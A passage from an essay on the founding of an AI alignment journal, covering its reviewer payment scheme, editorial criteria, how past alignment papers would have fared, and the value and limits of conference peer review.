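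The founders also criticize the alternatives. They consider traditional journals slow, expensive and unfamiliar with alignment, and they think workshops filter poorly. Online forums are fast, but all except the most popular work often gets no deep expert review.

They plan to pay reviewers, probably between $500 and $2,000 a paper. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, plus $100 for each week the review came in ahead of a four-week deadline. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered in two weeks, would earn $1,200. One reviewer would get another $300 for writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public guide to the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. NeurIPS readers have to gather this information from several reviews, which may predate the final version.

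The Alignment Journal started by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Several people from the earlier history are involved. Hadfield-Menell and Vanessa Kosoy are senior editors, and Paul Christiano is on the advisory board. Submissions should make a claim that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The claim can be a theorem, a formal framework or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The journal welcomes negative results and doesn't require strict novelty.

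These rules would have helped some of the work that conferences never published. "Logical Induction" and "Risks from Learned Optimization" seem to be exactly what the editors want. But the journal says it will decline benchmark papers without review, which would rule out "AI Safety Gridworlds". It will also decline agendas that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, so an editor would have had to judge whether "Concrete Problems" made one. To accept Christiano's own 2017 paper, the editors would have had to be convinced that it offered more than good results on robots and Atari games. The journal would therefore have published different alignment work, but not necessarily more of it.

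The founders have an obvious interest in finding fault with existing venues, and they give no figures to support their description of conferences. They are also describing conferences today, not those of 2015 to 2019. Judging by the papers accepted in that period, conferences were not closed to conceptual work on alignment, although they wanted it in mathematical form.

### The case for outside reviewers

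A defender of the conferences could reply that reviewing improved the papers. After revision, *Inverse Reward Design* and the Occam paper had clearer mathematics and gave fairer credit, and the researchers didn't have to give up anything they cared about. MIRI's proofs also benefited from an outside reader.

Clearer writing may also have helped these papers to be read. In the 2014 data, reviewers' confidence in their own judgement predicted an accepted paper's citations better than any other review score, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence thought this was probably because reviewers are more confident about well-written papers. If so, the request for clearer writing, which was the most common in the 22 reviews, was also one of the most useful.

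But reviewers miss a lot. Schaeffer and colleagues give an example from later work on learning from human preferences. In 2020, OpenAI researchers trained a language model to write summaries that people liked. Their paper included a formula for how far a model's output shifts when the model writes several answers and keeps only the best. Other researchers used the formula for years to study what happens when a system pursues a learned reward too hard. It was supposed to be exact, but it turned out to give only an upper limit.
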